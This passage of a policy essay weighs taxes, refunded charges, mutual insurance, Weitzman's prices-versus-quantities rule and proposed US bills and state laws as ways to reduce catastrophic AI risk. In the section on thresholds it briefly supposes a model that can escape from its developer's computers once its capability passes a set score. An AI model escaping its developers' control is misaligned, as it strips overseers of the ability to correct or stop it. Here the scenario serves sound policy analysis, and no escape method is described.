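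Gan also finds that customers should give up a larger share of their compute at the start, because safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month. In one version, they lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. In a version with less danger, it falls from 25 to 14 percent. Allowing the regulator to slow capability research as well improves the best tested result by less than one percentage point.

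A chip tax that followed this pattern would start high and fall, whereas legislatures often phase in new taxes gradually. The percentages come from a scenario, though, and the single lab has no competitors. In Gan's racing model, where labs compete, they used about a third of the benefit of better safety methods to go faster.

### An insurer owned by the labs

AI labs could also pool money for safety research without a tax. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have companies review one another's incidents, and pool safety research and development.

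Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes a mutual fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The insurer encouraged people to build in brick, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighters' equipment.

Suppose a $30 million research project would reduce each of three labs' expected accident costs by $15 million. No lab would pay for the project alone. Through a mutual, each could contribute $10 million and come out $5 million ahead. A lab would also have a reason to help its riskiest rival, because it would share the cost of that rival's accidents. Under a refunded charge, it would have the opposite incentive.

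Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses a legal rule that would make each lab partly liable for the others' catastrophes. This would give labs reason to monitor one another and share alignment technology, and could push them towards mutual insurance. Many of the largest US law firms already belong to mutual insurers, even though they compete for clients and could buy ordinary insurance.

A mutual would still have little reason to pay for research on the worst disasters, because it can't lose more than its members' money. The members might also agree on lenient standards, or on strict ones that a new competitor couldn't afford to meet. A government that relied on a mutual would need to supervise its standards and probably require the labs to join.

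### Weitzman's rule for choosing a price or a limit

Taxes, refunded charges and insurance premiums all let a lab take more risk if it pays more. A direct rule sets a limit that no lab may exceed at any price. A government that knew exactly what safety costs could get the same result with the right tax or the right limit. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains how to choose between them when the government is unsure of the cost.

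Suppose each further unit of safety costs the labs more than the last and benefits the public less. Let C″ be the slope of the marginal cost and B″ the slope of the marginal benefit, which is negative. Let σ² be the variance of the government's error about the cost. The advantage of a price over a limit is then

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

The price is better if Δ is positive, and the limit is better if Δ is negative. For example, if C″ is 1, B″ is −4 and σ² is 2, then Δ = 2 × (−4 + 1) ÷ 2 = −3, so the limit is better.

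A variance of 2 means that the government typically misjudges the marginal cost of safety by about 1.4. If safety turns out to be that much more expensive than expected, labs facing a tax would buy 1.4 fewer units of it than planned. The best response would be to buy only about 0.3 fewer, because the public's loss grows steeply as safety falls. A limit would make the labs buy the planned amount, which is about 0.3 too much. Society loses 3.2 from the mistake under the tax and 0.2 under the limit, and the difference is the 3 in the formula.

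If B″ were −0.25, Δ would be +0.75 and the tax would be better. Each additional unit of safety would then be worth nearly as much to the public as the one before, so it would make sense for developers to buy less safety when it is expensive and more when it is cheap.

The formula doesn't include uncertainty about the harm. A government that underestimates the danger will set a tax too low or a limit too loose, and the average loss from this mistake is the same either way. So difficulty estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't enough reason to prefer a limit to a tax.

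This changes if the harm and the cost of safety tend to be high together. The economist Robert Stavins extended Weitzman's formula to this case in 1996 by subtracting the covariance of the two errors, divided by C″. With a covariance of 1, the tax's advantage of 0.75 becomes a disadvantage of 0.25. AI may well fit this case, since a more capable system could be both more dangerous and harder to oversee. Under a tax, labs would then cut back on safety when the potential harm was high.

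### Thresholds of harm

A limit can work much better than a tax when harm jumps sharply at a threshold. Suppose a model can escape from its developer's computers once its capability score passes 100. A tax might keep most labs below 100, but a lab with an unusually profitable plan could pay the tax and build a model that scores 105. A limit of 95 would keep every lab that obeyed it below 100, with some room for error.

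That argument is weaker when nobody knows where the threshold is. If it were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, each extra point of capability would add one percentage point to the chance of crossing it, as judged from the start. Expected harm would rise in a straight line even though the actual harm came all at once, so B″ would be zero and a tax would be the better choice under Weitzman's formula. A limit of 95 would also offer little protection if the threshold were at 40.

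Weitzman's formula also assumes that labs can pay the tax and adjust their safety work in small steps. When the risk is catastrophic, a lab may be unable to pay, and its most important choice may be whether to release a model at all. Both problems favour a direct rule. Mandatory testing and approval also did better than a constant tax when developers were too optimistic about their own systems.

A lab just below a limit gains nothing by becoming safer, and a limit on a poor risk proxy can push labs towards other dangerous methods. The first problem is easier to fix, because a government can combine a limit with a charge. In the three-lab example, it could forbid any score above 25 and keep the refunded charge for scores below that. The riskiest lab would have to improve or stop, and all three would still gain from lowering their scores further.

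### The taxes that lawmakers have proposed

US lawmakers have mostly proposed AI taxes to deal with money, jobs and energy. Faivre and Cen describe several of these proposals. The last row of the table covers an academic proposal, Irwin, Wu and Barez's *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which is also the source of the idea, mentioned earlier, of collecting an AI charge where customers live.

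| Proposal | What it would charge | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's wealth fund bill | Stock of large AI companies, once | Public ownership of AI wealth |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms | Workers, infrastructure and the environment |
| Virginia's data centre tax | Electricity use | Costs of data centres |
| Token tax | AI use by final customers | Lost tax revenue, jobs and inequality |

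Virginia's legislators have approved their tax, and it appears to be the first in the United States tied directly to data centres' electricity use. None of the four, as described, charges a lab less for making its models safer. The Sanders tax would be especially unlikely to affect safety decisions, because a lab can't reduce a one-time charge on its stock by running more tests next year.

Taxes for revenue and taxes for safety have nearly opposite aims. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood look for taxes that could replace revenue from wages while distorting the economy as little as possible, and they leave existential risk aside. They would tax AI tokens only when they are sold to final customers, because taxing businesses' use of AI could discourage useful investment. A safety tax is meant to discourage some investment, and it would also need to cover AI agents working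 inside companies, which could be more dangerous than a chatbot used to plan holidays.

A government could still use the system for collecting a token tax to improve safety, by charging each lab a rate based on its risk score. Under Irwin and colleagues' plan for a token tax, the company that supplies the computing power would check how many tokens a lab had sold. If the check failed, the lab would pay a standard rate based on average use, and if that didn't work either, a closer audit would follow.

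### The safety rules that lawmakers have proposed

Lawmakers have proposed direct rules for catastrophic risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require labs to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version required independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

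The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow, which would act directly on the race that a tax or subsidy leaves in place. But most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues call this delay its biggest problem.

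The SAFE AI Act does involve some payments. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties for violations, and Hashim and colleagues report that developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Developers would pay for this liability only after the harm occurs, and no more than they are able to pay. Neither account mentions a tax on risk or a subsidy for labs' safety work.

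The draft Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, up from $15 million (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Roll Call reports that CAISI would also receive fees from licensing the organizations that check AI developers. This money would pay for public oversight, not for work inside the labs, so it avoids much of the problem of relabelled spending. Congress would still have to appropriate the authorized money separately, because an authorization only permits the spending.

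Under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to study the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire their auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The developers pay for this work, so the accord resembles a mandate without a legal penalty.

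Illinois and New York have passed binding laws. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is far less than the $3.4 billion tax calculated earlier for a one-in-a-million risk, and it punishes a lab for breaking the rules regardless of how dangerous its models are.

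Direct rules are attractive in practice because legislators can require an audit without agreeing on the dollar value of a catastrophe. Such rules could also make a risk charge easier to introduce later, because evaluators who had spent several years inside every frontier lab could compare the labs much better than a tax office starting from nothing.

### Passing a tax with a simple majority

A tax has one political advantage over these rules in the United States. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass taxes with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. A safety tax credit could use the same route, as the clean energy credits in the Inflation Reduction Act did. The president could still veto either one.

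Senators can remove a provision from a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. A flat tax on chips or revenue would probably meet this test. A risk charge might too, but senators could challenge the inspections and safety standards needed to set it, and a fully refunded charge would have to meet the test without raising any net revenue. The easiest tax to pass may therefore be a flat one, which gives labs no reason to be careful.

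A flat tax could still pay for the people who enforce direct rules. A 0.5 percent tax on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $82 million, almost enough to cover the proposed increase in CAISI's budget for a year.
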